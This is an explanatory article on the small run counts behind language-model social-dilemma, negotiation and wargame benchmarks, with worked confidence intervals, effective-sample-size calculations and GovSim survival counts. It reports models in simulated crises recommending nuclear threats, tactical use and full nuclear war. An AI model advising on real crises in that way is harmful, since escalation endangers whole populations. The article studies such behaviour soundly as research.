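# How few runs language-model negotiation, social-dilemma and escalation benchmarks use, and what those runs can show

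## The simulations and the rates they report

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Researchers turn one into an agent by giving it a role, a goal and a record of events so far, and treating its reply as a decision or a message. Since about 2023, some researchers have put several agents into one simulation to see how they deal with each other, for example when they fish the same lake, haggle over a price, or lead rival states in a crisis. The researchers then count how often the simulation ends badly and publish that as a rate.

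A run is one complete simulation. Many published rates are based on five to sixty runs, and a rate from so few can be far from the rate that thousands of runs would give. The size of the error depends on the number of runs, what counted as a bad ending, and how common bad endings are.

### Three kinds of simulation

The shared-resource studies have language models play out an old problem in economics, the overuse of a common good. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a version called GovSim, which other researchers have since extended. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately names a catch, the program removes the fish, and the agents see one another's catches and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent catches ten tons a month, the stock returns to 100 tons every time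 and the agents can fish indefinitely. If each catches twelve, the stock recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the third month's demand for 60 tons empties the lake.

Piatti and colleagues count a stock below 5 tons as a collapse, after which nothing grows back. Their survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months. They also wrote a pasture version and a polluted-river version with the same arithmetic. Of the fifteen models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, 53.3% across the three versions. Several models never kept the resource going past the first month.

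The definition of failure can greatly change the reported rate. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a GovSim fishery in which each agent needs seven units of fish per round, draws on savings when its catch falls short, and drops out permanently when its savings run out. Rehm's main measure counts a run as a success only if it reaches the twelfth and last round and no agent has starved. Among the runs with plentiful fish and no rule-making, 72.5% reached the last round with at least one agent still active, but only 52.5% did so without starvation.

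In the bargaining studies, two agents exchange offers until one accepts or the rounds run out. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, set up three games: a swap of two goods that each side holds in unequal amounts, a division of $100, and a sale. In the sale, the object cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency and is worth 60 to the buyer, and neither side knows the other's figure. Any price between 40 and 60 leaves both better off, so a game that ends without a sale is a breakdown, meaning a failure to reach a deal that would have benefited every party. Bianchi and colleagues reported win rates and average payoffs. The win rates exclude ties, including games in which nothing changed hands, so they don't show how often breakdowns occurred.

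Breakdowns look uncommon in recent studies that count deals directly. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached agreement in 98.4% of cases when the buyer opened and 99.4% when the seller did, against a game-theoretic benchmark of 100%. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated business for a year, 73 of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers (0.6%) ended without a deal.

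In the third kind of simulation, agents control states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) assigned eight fictional nations to eight copies of one model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences for the next day. Rivera and colleagues calculated an escalation score, since no single event marks failure in this design. They weighted each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and added the weights. They also reported the percentage of all actions that were violent or nuclear. This rate is per action, unlike a survival rate, which is per run.

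Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports the share of games in which each model crossed each of four thresholds: nuclear signalling, use of tactical weapons, threats of strategic strikes, and full strategic war. From here on, "catastrophic outcome" means the worst ending a simulation allows, which in this one is full strategic war.

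These crisis rates reach readers outside the research literature because armed forces have begun to consult language models. Rivera and colleagues cite the US Department of Defense's 2023 tests of five models on military planning. They also presented their own results in a brief for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), which urges caution toward any proposal to use such models in military and foreign-policy decisions. In February 2026, Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported to a general audience that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of 21 games in Payne's study. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told the outlet, but models already advise human strategists and will do so more. Rivera and colleagues describe their own work as a proof of concept and warn against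 extrapolating from simulated wargames to real events, a warning that is easily lost when a percentage appears in a headline.

### Why the same simulation can end in two ways

A condition is one combination of model, scenario and settings. Researchers pool the runs of a condition to get its rate, and they need several runs because the same model can reach different outcomes in the same scenario.

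Much of the variation begins with the way a model picks words. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token it could write next, the model computes a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. With z_i for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the agent has a 64% chance of taking the top choice, looking up the order, and a 1.9% chance of taking the bottom one, denying the request. These probabilities are 87% and 0.1% at temperature 0.5, and 45% and 7.9% at temperature 2. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 therefore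 makes the least likely action almost a hundred times more likely. A rate of rare, drastic actions measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

The random draws come from a generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its starting number, the seed. The draws repeat exactly if the seed, model, text, software and hardware are all the same. Changing the seed changes the draws, and a small early difference can grow. For example, if an agent writes "12" where it might have written "10", fewer fish remain in the lake, the other agents see the larger catch and discuss it, and every later prompt contains a different history.

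Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, since the program then always takes the top-scoring token. Piatti and colleagues did this to make their results reproducible, but their runs still differed. Their best result, GPT-4o's 53.3%, is 8 survivals in 15 runs, with five runs for each of the three versions. If each version's five runs had all ended the same way, the total would have been 0, 5, 10 or 15, so at least one version survived in some runs and collapsed in others.

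Some of the remaining variation comes from the computers that run the model. In an experiment reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. According to the language benchmark *M-GATE* (2026), some reasoning models do not accept a temperature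 of zero.

The simulation itself can add randomness. When the agents in GovSim ask for more fish than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish unit by unit at random. In Payne's game, there is a small chance that an accident will replace a leader's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that leader's side knows it was an accident.

### What a rate estimates

Because runs vary, each condition has an underlying probability of failure, which is the share of runs that would fail if the simulation were repeated indefinitely. The observed failure rate is only an estimate of this probability, and it changes from one batch of runs to the next.

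If two of ten negotiations between the same two models in the same scenario break down, the observed rate is 20%. Even if the underlying probability is also 20%, a batch of ten negotiations would produce exactly two breakdowns only 30% of the time. About one batch in nine would have no breakdowns, and about one in eight would have four or more. Three research teams could therefore run the same experiment correctly and report rates of 0%, 20% and 40%.

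This calculation assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one negotiation has no bearing on the outcome of another. Separate runs with fresh random draws usually come close to this, but events within a run do not. If one nation in a crisis game launches a missile, the other seven respond to it, so their responses are not separate pieces of evidence about the model. The uncertainty of a rate depends on how many independent units a study has, where an independent unit is the smallest piece of data whose outcome is not tied to that of another.

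A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty as a range. For 2 breakdowns in 10 negotiations, the exact 95% interval, calculated directly from the probabilities of counts such as those above, runs from 2.5% to 55.6%. If the true probability of a breakdown were 2.5%, two or more breakdowns would occur in only about one in forty sets of ten negotiations. If it were 55.6%, two or fewer would be equally rare. Any probability in between fits the data reasonably well, so the result is consistent both with a pair of models that almost always reach a deal and with a pair that fail more often than not.

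The "95%" means that intervals computed this way for many such studies would contain the true probability at least 95% of the time in the long run. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it; that claim would also require assumptions about which probabilities were plausible before the experiment. The interval accounts only for chance variation between runs of that one condition. Rivera and colleagues say that the details of their prompts probably affected how the models behaved, and a changed prompt creates a new condition with its own underlying probability.

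### Common failure and rare catastrophe

A reader choosing a model to negotiate for a company may want to know from these rates whether failure is common. Deciding whether a model should advise a general staff requires asking whether catastrophe is rare enough, and that question needs a very different amount of evidence.

A handful of runs can often show whether a problem occurs at all. If negotiations in some condition break down 30% of the time, the chance of seeing no breakdowns in ten runs is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The researchers will almost certainly see the problem, even if they cannot tell whether its true rate is 15% or 50%.

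Now let the failure be a nuclear war that breaks out in 1 run of every 100. Each run has a 99% chance of passing without one, and the chance that ten independent runs all do is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.904.

A ten-run study of this model would therefore report no nuclear war nine times out of ten. Rivera and colleagues ran each condition ten times. A study would need 69 runs to have an even chance of seeing at least one nuclear war, and about 300 to have a 95% chance.

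Whether 1 in 100 is rare enough depends on how often people would use the model. If they used it in a hundred crises, each with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%.

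## How many runs the studies used and what counts as one run

To judge a published rate, a reader needs the number of independent runs behind it. Papers usually give that number in the methods section, often alongside much larger ones. Payne's crisis study has 329 turns and about 780,000 words of model reasoning, but these come from 21 games, each of which is one complete crisis.

### Run counts in eleven studies

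Six more studies from 2026 help to show the range, and two of them concern shared resources. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether telling the agents in GovSim how they stand toward one another, for example that they trust or distrust each other, changes how well they conserve the fish. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) replaces the lake with an electricity reserve. Four copies of one model draw on it for 24 rounds and cannot communicate.

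Two other studies use games in which the choice that is best for an individual can hurt the group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players pay into a common fund over ten rounds and may lose all their savings if the fund misses its target. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write strategies as short computer programs, then let groups of up to 256 programs play each other.

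The remaining two studies deal with bargaining and nuclear policy. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model play three representatives who choose a plan by vote. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models written questions, with no interaction.

The table below covers only a selection of studies, so it cannot show what is typical of the field. Several of its totals and larger counts come from multiplying figures that the papers report separately.

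| Study | Date | Runs per condition | Total runs | Larger count | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | 2024 | 5 | 195 for the 13 models in the main comparison | Up to 60 catches per run | Run |
| Rivera and colleagues | 2024 | 10 | 150 | 1,120 agent-turns per condition | Run |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2024 | 60 per ordered pair of models in each game; 80 per pair in the persona tests | At least 2,880 | Up to 10 rounds of offers per game | Game |
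| Payne | Feb 2026 | 6 per pair of different models; 1 per model against itself | 21 | 329 turns; about 780,000 words | Game |
| Willis and colleagues | May 2026 | 200 per group mix | 200 for every mix, group size, model and game | 9,216 strategies | Strategy or game, depending on the question |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Jul 2026 | 10 | 180 | 17,280 agent-rounds | Run |
| Shen and colleagues | Aug 2026 | 5 | 480 in the three-agent games with positive or negative relations | Up to 180 catches per three-agent condition | Run |
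| Rehm | Sep 2026 | 5 per model, pooled to 40 | 360 | 2,171 proposed laws; 5,760 ballots in a separate test | Run, paired by seed |
| Huynh and colleagues | Oct 2026 | 10 | 3,950 | 600 contributions per condition when a model plays itself | Game |
| Ali | Nov 2026 | 60 paired games in each of two experiments; 18 games in a third | 138 | 1,644 model calls | Game |
| Jensen and colleagues | 2026 | 5 repeats per prompt | None (single questions) | 380,560 responses | Scenario |

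In the persona tests of Bianchi and colleagues, the second player was told to act cunning or desperate, or received no such instruction.

A study can have a large total but few runs per condition. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games, more than any other study here with a stated total, but they spread them over 395 conditions. Each condition has ten games, the same as in the 150-run study by Rivera and colleagues, so a rate for any one condition is as uncertain as in that smaller study. Huynh and colleagues used the additional games to test different levels of risk, changes to the prompt, scripted partners and groups that mix two models.

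Splitting the games by condition leaves even fewer in each group. In Payne, twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 played each other three times with a deadline and three times without, so any claim about how a deadline changes play between these two models is based on three games of each kind.

Pooling makes the reported number of runs larger. Piatti and colleagues combined three versions of the game to get 15 runs per model, and Rehm combined eight models to get 40 runs per setting. In both studies, each model had five runs per scenario.

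### Finding the independent unit

One way to find the independent unit is to start with the smallest thing a study records, such as an action, and ask whether knowing one would help predict another. If it would, the reader can ask the same question about the next larger grouping.

In a crisis game, a nation's actions on a given day are all responses to the same prompt, and the days and nations within a run are also linked. Separate runs share only their condition, so each run counts as one independent observation.

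Agents' results can depend on each other even when the agents don't communicate. In the energy simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, no agent sees what the others have withdrawn, but all four draw on the same reserve, which carries over from one round to the next. If one agent takes a lot early on, the other three face a lower reserve for the rest of the run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore don't treat agents or rounds as independent observations. They calculate one result per run and report the average and spread of the results from ten runs.

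Huynh and colleagues use the game as their unit of analysis for a similar reason. All six players see the same record of contributions, and when a group misses its target, a single lottery decides whether they all lose their savings. Counting each player's loss separately would therefore count the same draw six times.

The same principle applies to confidence intervals. Shen and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by randomly resampling the collected data. They resampled complete runs, keeping each run's agents and months together. Resampling single months would have treated each month as an independent experiment and made the intervals too narrow.

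The 329 turns in Payne come from 21 games, with an average of about 16 turns each. They are not 329 separate trials, because the choices in a game respond to what happened earlier in it. There were 21 opportunities for a crisis to end in full strategic war. For questions about single turns, such as how often a leader's action matched its announced intention, the evidence is equivalent to somewhere between 21 and 329 separate trials, depending on how similar the turns within a game are.

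### From correlation to an effective sample size

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). When data come in groups, such as the turns of a run, the ICC is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

Here σ²_between measures how much the groups differ, and σ²_within measures how much the items inside a group differ. An ICC of 0 means two turns from the same run are no more alike than two turns from different runs. An ICC of 1 means all turns in a run are the same and only the runs differ.

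The ICC is also the correlation between two items from the same group, which makes it possible to calculate the cost of grouping. Suppose a group has m items, each with variance σ². The variance of their average is

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The part before the bracket is the variance that independent items would give. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance:

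design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would estimate the average equally well.

Take the design that Rivera and colleagues used, with 10 runs of 8 agents over 14 turns. Each run has 8 × 14 = 112 agent-turns, and the condition has 1,120. If the ICC were 0.9, the design effect would be 1 + 111 × 0.9 = 100.9 and the effective sample size 1,120 / 100.9, or about 11. Other values of the ICC give these results:

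| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,120 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 531 |
| 0.1 | 12.1 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 56.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100.9 | 11 |
| 1 | 112 | 10 |

When the ICC is high, longer runs barely increase the effective sample size. At an ICC of 0.5, doubling each run to 28 turns raises it from 19.8 to 19.9, while doubling the number of runs to 20 raises it to 39.6.

The right ICC depends on the question. If the question is whether a run ends in nuclear war, all 112 agent-turns in a run share one answer, so the ICC is 1 and the effective sample size is 10, the number of runs.

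The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effective sample size for the share of actions that are violent. In the scenario without a prior conflict, GPT-3.5's agents took about 570 actions per run, and Rivera and colleagues reported that 2.00% of actions were violent, plus or minus 0.86 percentage points. If all 5,700 actions in the ten runs had been independent, the margin would have been about 0.36 points. The reported margin is 2.4 times as wide, which implies a design effect of about 5.6, so the 5,700 actions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

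The corresponding ICC is only 0.008, but each run contains hundreds of actions, so the effective sample size is less than a fifth of the nominal one.

A study can therefore estimate a percentage of actions fairly well but have very little evidence about how runs end. A reader who sees a narrow interval should check whether it describes actions or how runs end.

### When separate runs share something

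Separate runs are not always independent for the question being studied. For each setting, Rehm pools 40 runs, five from each of eight models. Some models conserve fish better than others, so two runs of the same model are more alike than two runs of different models. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) within a model were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 40 runs would count as about 13 independent runs.

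This correction is needed if the rate is meant to describe language models in general. The sample is then the eight models, and adding runs of the same eight would not make it more representative. If the rate describes only the average of these eight models, each with equal weight, all 40 runs count.

Willis and colleagues present a similar choice. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies to serve the group's interest and 512 to serve its own. The researchers then sampled 200 games for each mix of the two. When a group of 256 strategies comes entirely from the first set, each game uses half the set, and any two games share 128 strategies on average. Sampling thousands more games would show precisely how these strategies behave together, but it would reveal little about what the model would write if asked again, because the independent unit for that question is the strategy.

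Runs can also depend on earlier runs. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers bargain over prices. Most of the negotiators were hand-written or specially trained programs, but the study also tested nine language models. The market with equal numbers of shippers and carriers had 400 negotiations in sequence. The price at which a shipper could sell its goods drifted, and 80% of its deviation from the long-run level (on a logarithmic scale) carried over from one negotiation to the next.

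For a series with such a carry-over r, a standard approximation for the effective sample size is

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r) = 400 × 0.2 / 1.8 ≈ 44.

The average sale price over 400 negotiations is therefore about as uncertain as an average over 44 independent ones. This affects comparisons between programs less, because the outcomes compared come from the same negotiation, where all shippers face the same sale price.

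### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The largest number in the table, 380,560, comes from a study that had no runs in the sense used here. Jensen and colleagues, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, wanted to know how models answer questions about nuclear policy and how stable the answers are.

Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. Seventy-six concern escalation in a crisis or war. There are 25 each on arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons to the state being advised, and intervention against another state's nuclear program. In one escalation scenario, an adversary's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal, and the model must recommend what the state should do next.

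The study turned each scenario into many prompts by changing which state receives the advice. In the escalation scenarios, that state was one of nine nuclear powers, and each prompt had three versions. One had no additional text, while the other two called the threat existential and mentioned either a strategic or a tactical nuclear strike as a possible response. This produced 5,916 escalation prompts and 9,514 prompts in total. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 9,514 × 8 × 5 = 380,560 responses.

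In the escalation prompts, a model chose between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The program shuffled the options each time because models can favor an answer based on its position. The main measure is the nuclear-option rate, the share of responses that choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. It ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of the nuclear responses were threats. Recommendations of nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's escalation responses, and Claude made none.

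Each model gave 29,580 escalation responses, or about 389 per scenario. Many of these responses answer nearly identical questions that differ by a country name or an extra sentence. Jensen and colleagues therefore use the scenario as the unit of analysis. They calculate a model's rate within each scenario, average the 76 rates with equal weight, and compute confidence intervals by resampling scenarios.

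The choice of unit can greatly change the margin of error. If GLM's 29,580 responses were independent, its 23% rate would have a margin of about half a percentage point. If GLM instead answered every prompt of a scenario the same way, the study would have only 76 independent answers and a margin of about 9.5 points. The true margin lies between these two.

Repeating a prompt adds less precision than using the same number of separate prompts. The paper reports agreement among the five repeats as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On the escalation prompts, alpha ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek to 0.78 for Gemini. Alpha behaves much like an ICC, so it can roughly replace the ICC in the design effect formula. By this estimate, five repeats of a prompt give about as much precision as 1.8 answers to separate prompts for DeepSeek and 1.2 for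 Gemini.

The repeats show how unstable the answers are. All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some repeats and a non-nuclear one in others. Such prompts account for 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. Asking DeepSeek only once would therefore often have produced a nuclear recommendation that it would not have repeated, or missed one that it would have given on the next try.

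The benchmark's size is mainly useful for comparisons. All models answer the same prompts, so differences between mild and severe scenarios largely cancel out. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models showed statistically significant differences. The average nuclear-option rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Calling the threat existential and mentioning a strategic strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. A simulation with ten runs per condition could not measure effects this small, because its rates can only change in steps of ten points.

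The tests treated each response as the unit. They shuffled the labels of the responses within each scenario and checked how often chance alone produced an equally large gap. A significant result therefore means that two models differ on these 76 scenarios. Repeating the existing prompts cannot settle whether the models would differ on 76 new scenarios, because that depends on how much the gap varies from scenario to scenario.

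The benchmark also cannot show how a crisis develops, because each prompt is a single question. No adversary responds, and the model never faces the consequences of its previous choice. Suppose that each decision in a crisis presented a new scenario of the same average severity, and that earlier choices did not influence later ones. An 8% chance of a nuclear option at each decision would then give a 69% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁴) of at least one in a crisis with 14 decisions. In an interactive simulation, however, an early threat may lead the other side to back down or attack, and either response would change later decisions.

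The fixed options are another simplification. When a sample of prompts included "None of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across the four subjects, most of the alternatives the models proposed either combined listed options or attached conditions to them. In the main test, a model that prefers to negotiate while holding a threat in reserve has to pick one or the other, and the nuclear-option rate depends partly on which it picks.

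### Many calls, few games

Ali's bargaining study had far fewer responses, with 1,644 calls, each a request to a model for one action. Ali notes that this figure counts executions, not independent pieces of evidence, and bases the statistical inference on games.

Each game in the two main experiments takes nine calls: one request, two offers and six votes. Sixty games therefore take 540 calls. First, a representative who would lose under the plan that is best for the proposer requests a plan. Two copies of the proposer then receive this request, the same table of payoffs and the same random seed. In the final experiment, the only difference is that one copy also sees how many of the three groups would gain from each plan. Each copy makes an offer, and three representatives vote on it.

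Ali records for each game whether the additional information changed the outcome, which gives 60 paired comparisons. The 120 offers should not be counted as independent negotiations, because the two offers in a game share nearly everything. If a payoff table makes a fair deal easy to find, it does so for both proposers. Pairing removes the differences between easy and difficult games from the comparison, so 60 pairs can give a more precise estimate of the effect than 120 unrelated games split evenly between the two conditions.

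An earlier part of the study, on voting rules, has an even larger gap between calls and games. GPT-4.1 played each of 18 games under both majority rule and unanimity, with two versions of the messages that representatives could see. This took 396 calls and produced 72 votes on final offers. Ali averaged the results from the two message versions within each game before comparing the rules, which leaves 18 independent units. The three groups had the same interests in six of the games, so only the other 12 provide evidence on how the voting rule works when interests conflict.

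## How uncertain a collapse rate from fifteen runs is

GovSim is a useful case for studying what a few runs can show, because Piatti and colleagues published detailed results and other researchers have repeated and extended the simulation. Five agents draw on a stock of 100 units that doubles every month, and a run counts as a survival if the stock stays at 5 or above for twelve months.

The group can take half of the stock in any month without shrinking it, since the other half doubles. With h for the stock and x for the group's total catch, the sustainable limit is the largest x for which

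2 × (h − x) ≥ h.

The limit falls with the stock, from ten tons per agent in a full lake to six in a lake of 60 tons. A group that has overfished can recover by catching less for a while. If each of the five agents takes two tons from a lake of 60, 50 tons remain and the lake is full again the next month. Many groups could not recover because the agents fish before they first talk, and their first requests emptied the lake.

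### The 2024 results as counts

Each published survival rate is the share of 15 runs in which the model survived, so one more survival would have raised any of these rates by 6.7 percentage points. GPT-4o survived in 8 runs (53.3%), Claude-3 Opus in 7 (46.7%), GPT-4-turbo in 6 (40.0%), Qwen-110B in 3 (20.0%) and GPT-4 in 1 (6.7%). The other eight models in the main comparison never survived.

Cost helps explain the small number of runs. A full twelve-month run cost about $5 with GPT-4o, $20 with Claude-3 Opus and $30 with GPT-4, and Piatti and colleagues spent about $1,500 in total on commercial models. In their main results, they report 95% intervals for the average number of months survived, the catch and several other measures, but not for the survival rate.

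### Three ways to compute the missing interval

The formula in most introductory textbooks treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve. With p̂ for the observed rate and n for the number of runs, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

For GPT-4o, the formula gives 0.533 ± 0.252, or 28.1% to 78.6%. For GPT-4, it gives 0.067 ± 0.126, or −6.0% to 19.3%, although a survival rate cannot be negative. The formula fails here because it makes the interval symmetric around the observed rate even when that rate is close to 0% or 100%, and because it estimates the spread from the observed rate, which may be far from the true rate. For a model that survives none of its runs, the estimated spread is zero, so the interval contains only 0%.

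The Wilson interval, published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927, avoids the second problem by calculating the spread from each candidate for the true rate. A candidate p belongs in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / n.

Solving this for p, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

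The interval's center lies between the observed rate and 50%, and its limits stay between 0% and 100%. GPT-4's interval is centered on 15.5% and runs from 1.2% to 29.8%.

The exact interval, already used for the ten negotiations, places each limit where a count at least as extreme as the observed one has a 2.5% chance. If x of n runs survive, the lower limit L and upper limit U are the solutions of

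Σ (k from x to n) C(n, k) L^k (1 − L)^(n−k) = 0.025

Σ (k from 0 to x) C(n, k) U^k (1 − U)^(n−k) = 0.025,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs survive. With GPT-4's single survival, the first equation becomes 1 − (1 − L)^15 = 0.025, so L is about 0.2%. The second becomes (1 − U)^15 + 15U(1 − U)^14 = 0.025, so U is about 31.9%.

The three methods give these 95% intervals for the survival rates:

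| Model | Survivals in 15 runs | Bell-curve | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 (53.3%) | 28.1% to 78.6% | 30.1% to 75.2% | 26.6% to 78.7% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 (46.7%) | 21.4% to 71.9% | 24.8% to 69.9% | 21.3% to 73.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 (40.0%) | 15.2% to 64.8% | 19.8% to 64.3% | 16.3% to 67.7% |
| Qwen-110B | 3 (20.0%) | −0.2% to 40.2% | 7.0% to 45.2% | 4.3% to 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | 1 (6.7%) | −6.0% to 19.3% | 1.2% to 29.8% | 0.2% to 31.9% |
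| Eight other models | 0 each | 0% to 0% | 0% to 20.4% | 0% to 21.8% |

The collapse rate is 100% minus the survival rate. GPT-4o's groups collapsed in 46.7% of runs, with an exact interval from 21.3% to 73.4%, so the data are consistent with an underlying collapse rate anywhere from about one in five to nearly three in four. Piatti and colleagues say in their abstract that the highest survival rate is below 54%. That is correct for the 15 runs, but the underlying rate could be well above 54%.

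### Which interval to use

An interval method is judged by its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true rate. Suppose a model's true survival rate is 10%. In about a fifth of 15-run studies, no runs would survive, and the bell-curve interval of 0% to 0% would not contain the true rate. Adding up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals do contain 10% gives a coverage of 79% for the bell-curve method, 94% for Wilson and 99% for exact.

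Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this more broadly. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for large samples. They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% bell-curve intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

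Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. They consider the exact interval too wide, since its coverage is usually above 95%. The Bayesian interval depends on how plausible each rate is assumed to be before the experiment. If all rates are assumed equally plausible, GPT-4o's 8 survivals give a 95% probability that the true rate is between 29.9% and 75.3%. This range is almost the same as the Wilson interval.

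Later work also criticizes the bell curve but is less critical of the exact interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%. Its lowest coverage was 89%, at a sample size of 11 and a true rate of 95%. The exact interval almost always covered more than 95%, and the paper describes the added width as modest. It describes every method it compared as reasonable except the bell curve, and recommends the Agresti-Coull interval, which is closely related to Wilson's.

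Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes/no rate computed from 15 to 100 observations and advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations, a cutoff based only loosely on simulations. The 15 pooled runs of a GovSim model just meet this cutoff, but the five runs of a single scenario fall below it.

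For GPT-4o, the choice of interval makes little difference, since the exact interval is 52 percentage points wide and the Wilson interval is 45. The exact interval is safer when underestimating a failure rate would be a serious mistake, because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is. None of these methods can make up for a small sample, and all of them assume that the 15 runs are independent and have the same probability of survival. Both assumptions are questionable in GovSim.

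### Pooling three scenarios

The fishery, the pasture and the river share the same arithmetic, but their results differ. These are the survivals out of five runs each:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o's 53.3% is therefore an average of 100%, 20% and 40%, and does not describe its results in any of the three scenarios. Some of this unevenness could be chance, since even a model with the same survival probability in every scenario would rarely survive equally often in each. If the probabilities were equal, a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur about 7% of the time for GPT-4o and for Claude-3 Opus, but only 0.6% of the time for GPT-4-turbo. This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4-turbo's survival probability depends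 on the scenario.

Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery may be easier because the agents only have to think about fish, while the pasture involves both grass and sheep, and the river both water and production. Claude-3 Opus does not fit this explanation well, because it survived more often in the pasture than in the fishery. With five runs of each, though, the difference could easily be chance.

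Reporting the scenarios separately avoids the misleading average but makes the intervals much wider. GPT-4o's exact interval is 47.8% to 100% for the fishery, 0.5% to 71.6% for the pasture and 5.3% to 85.3% for the river. The perfect score in the fishery is consistent with a model that fails there about half the time.

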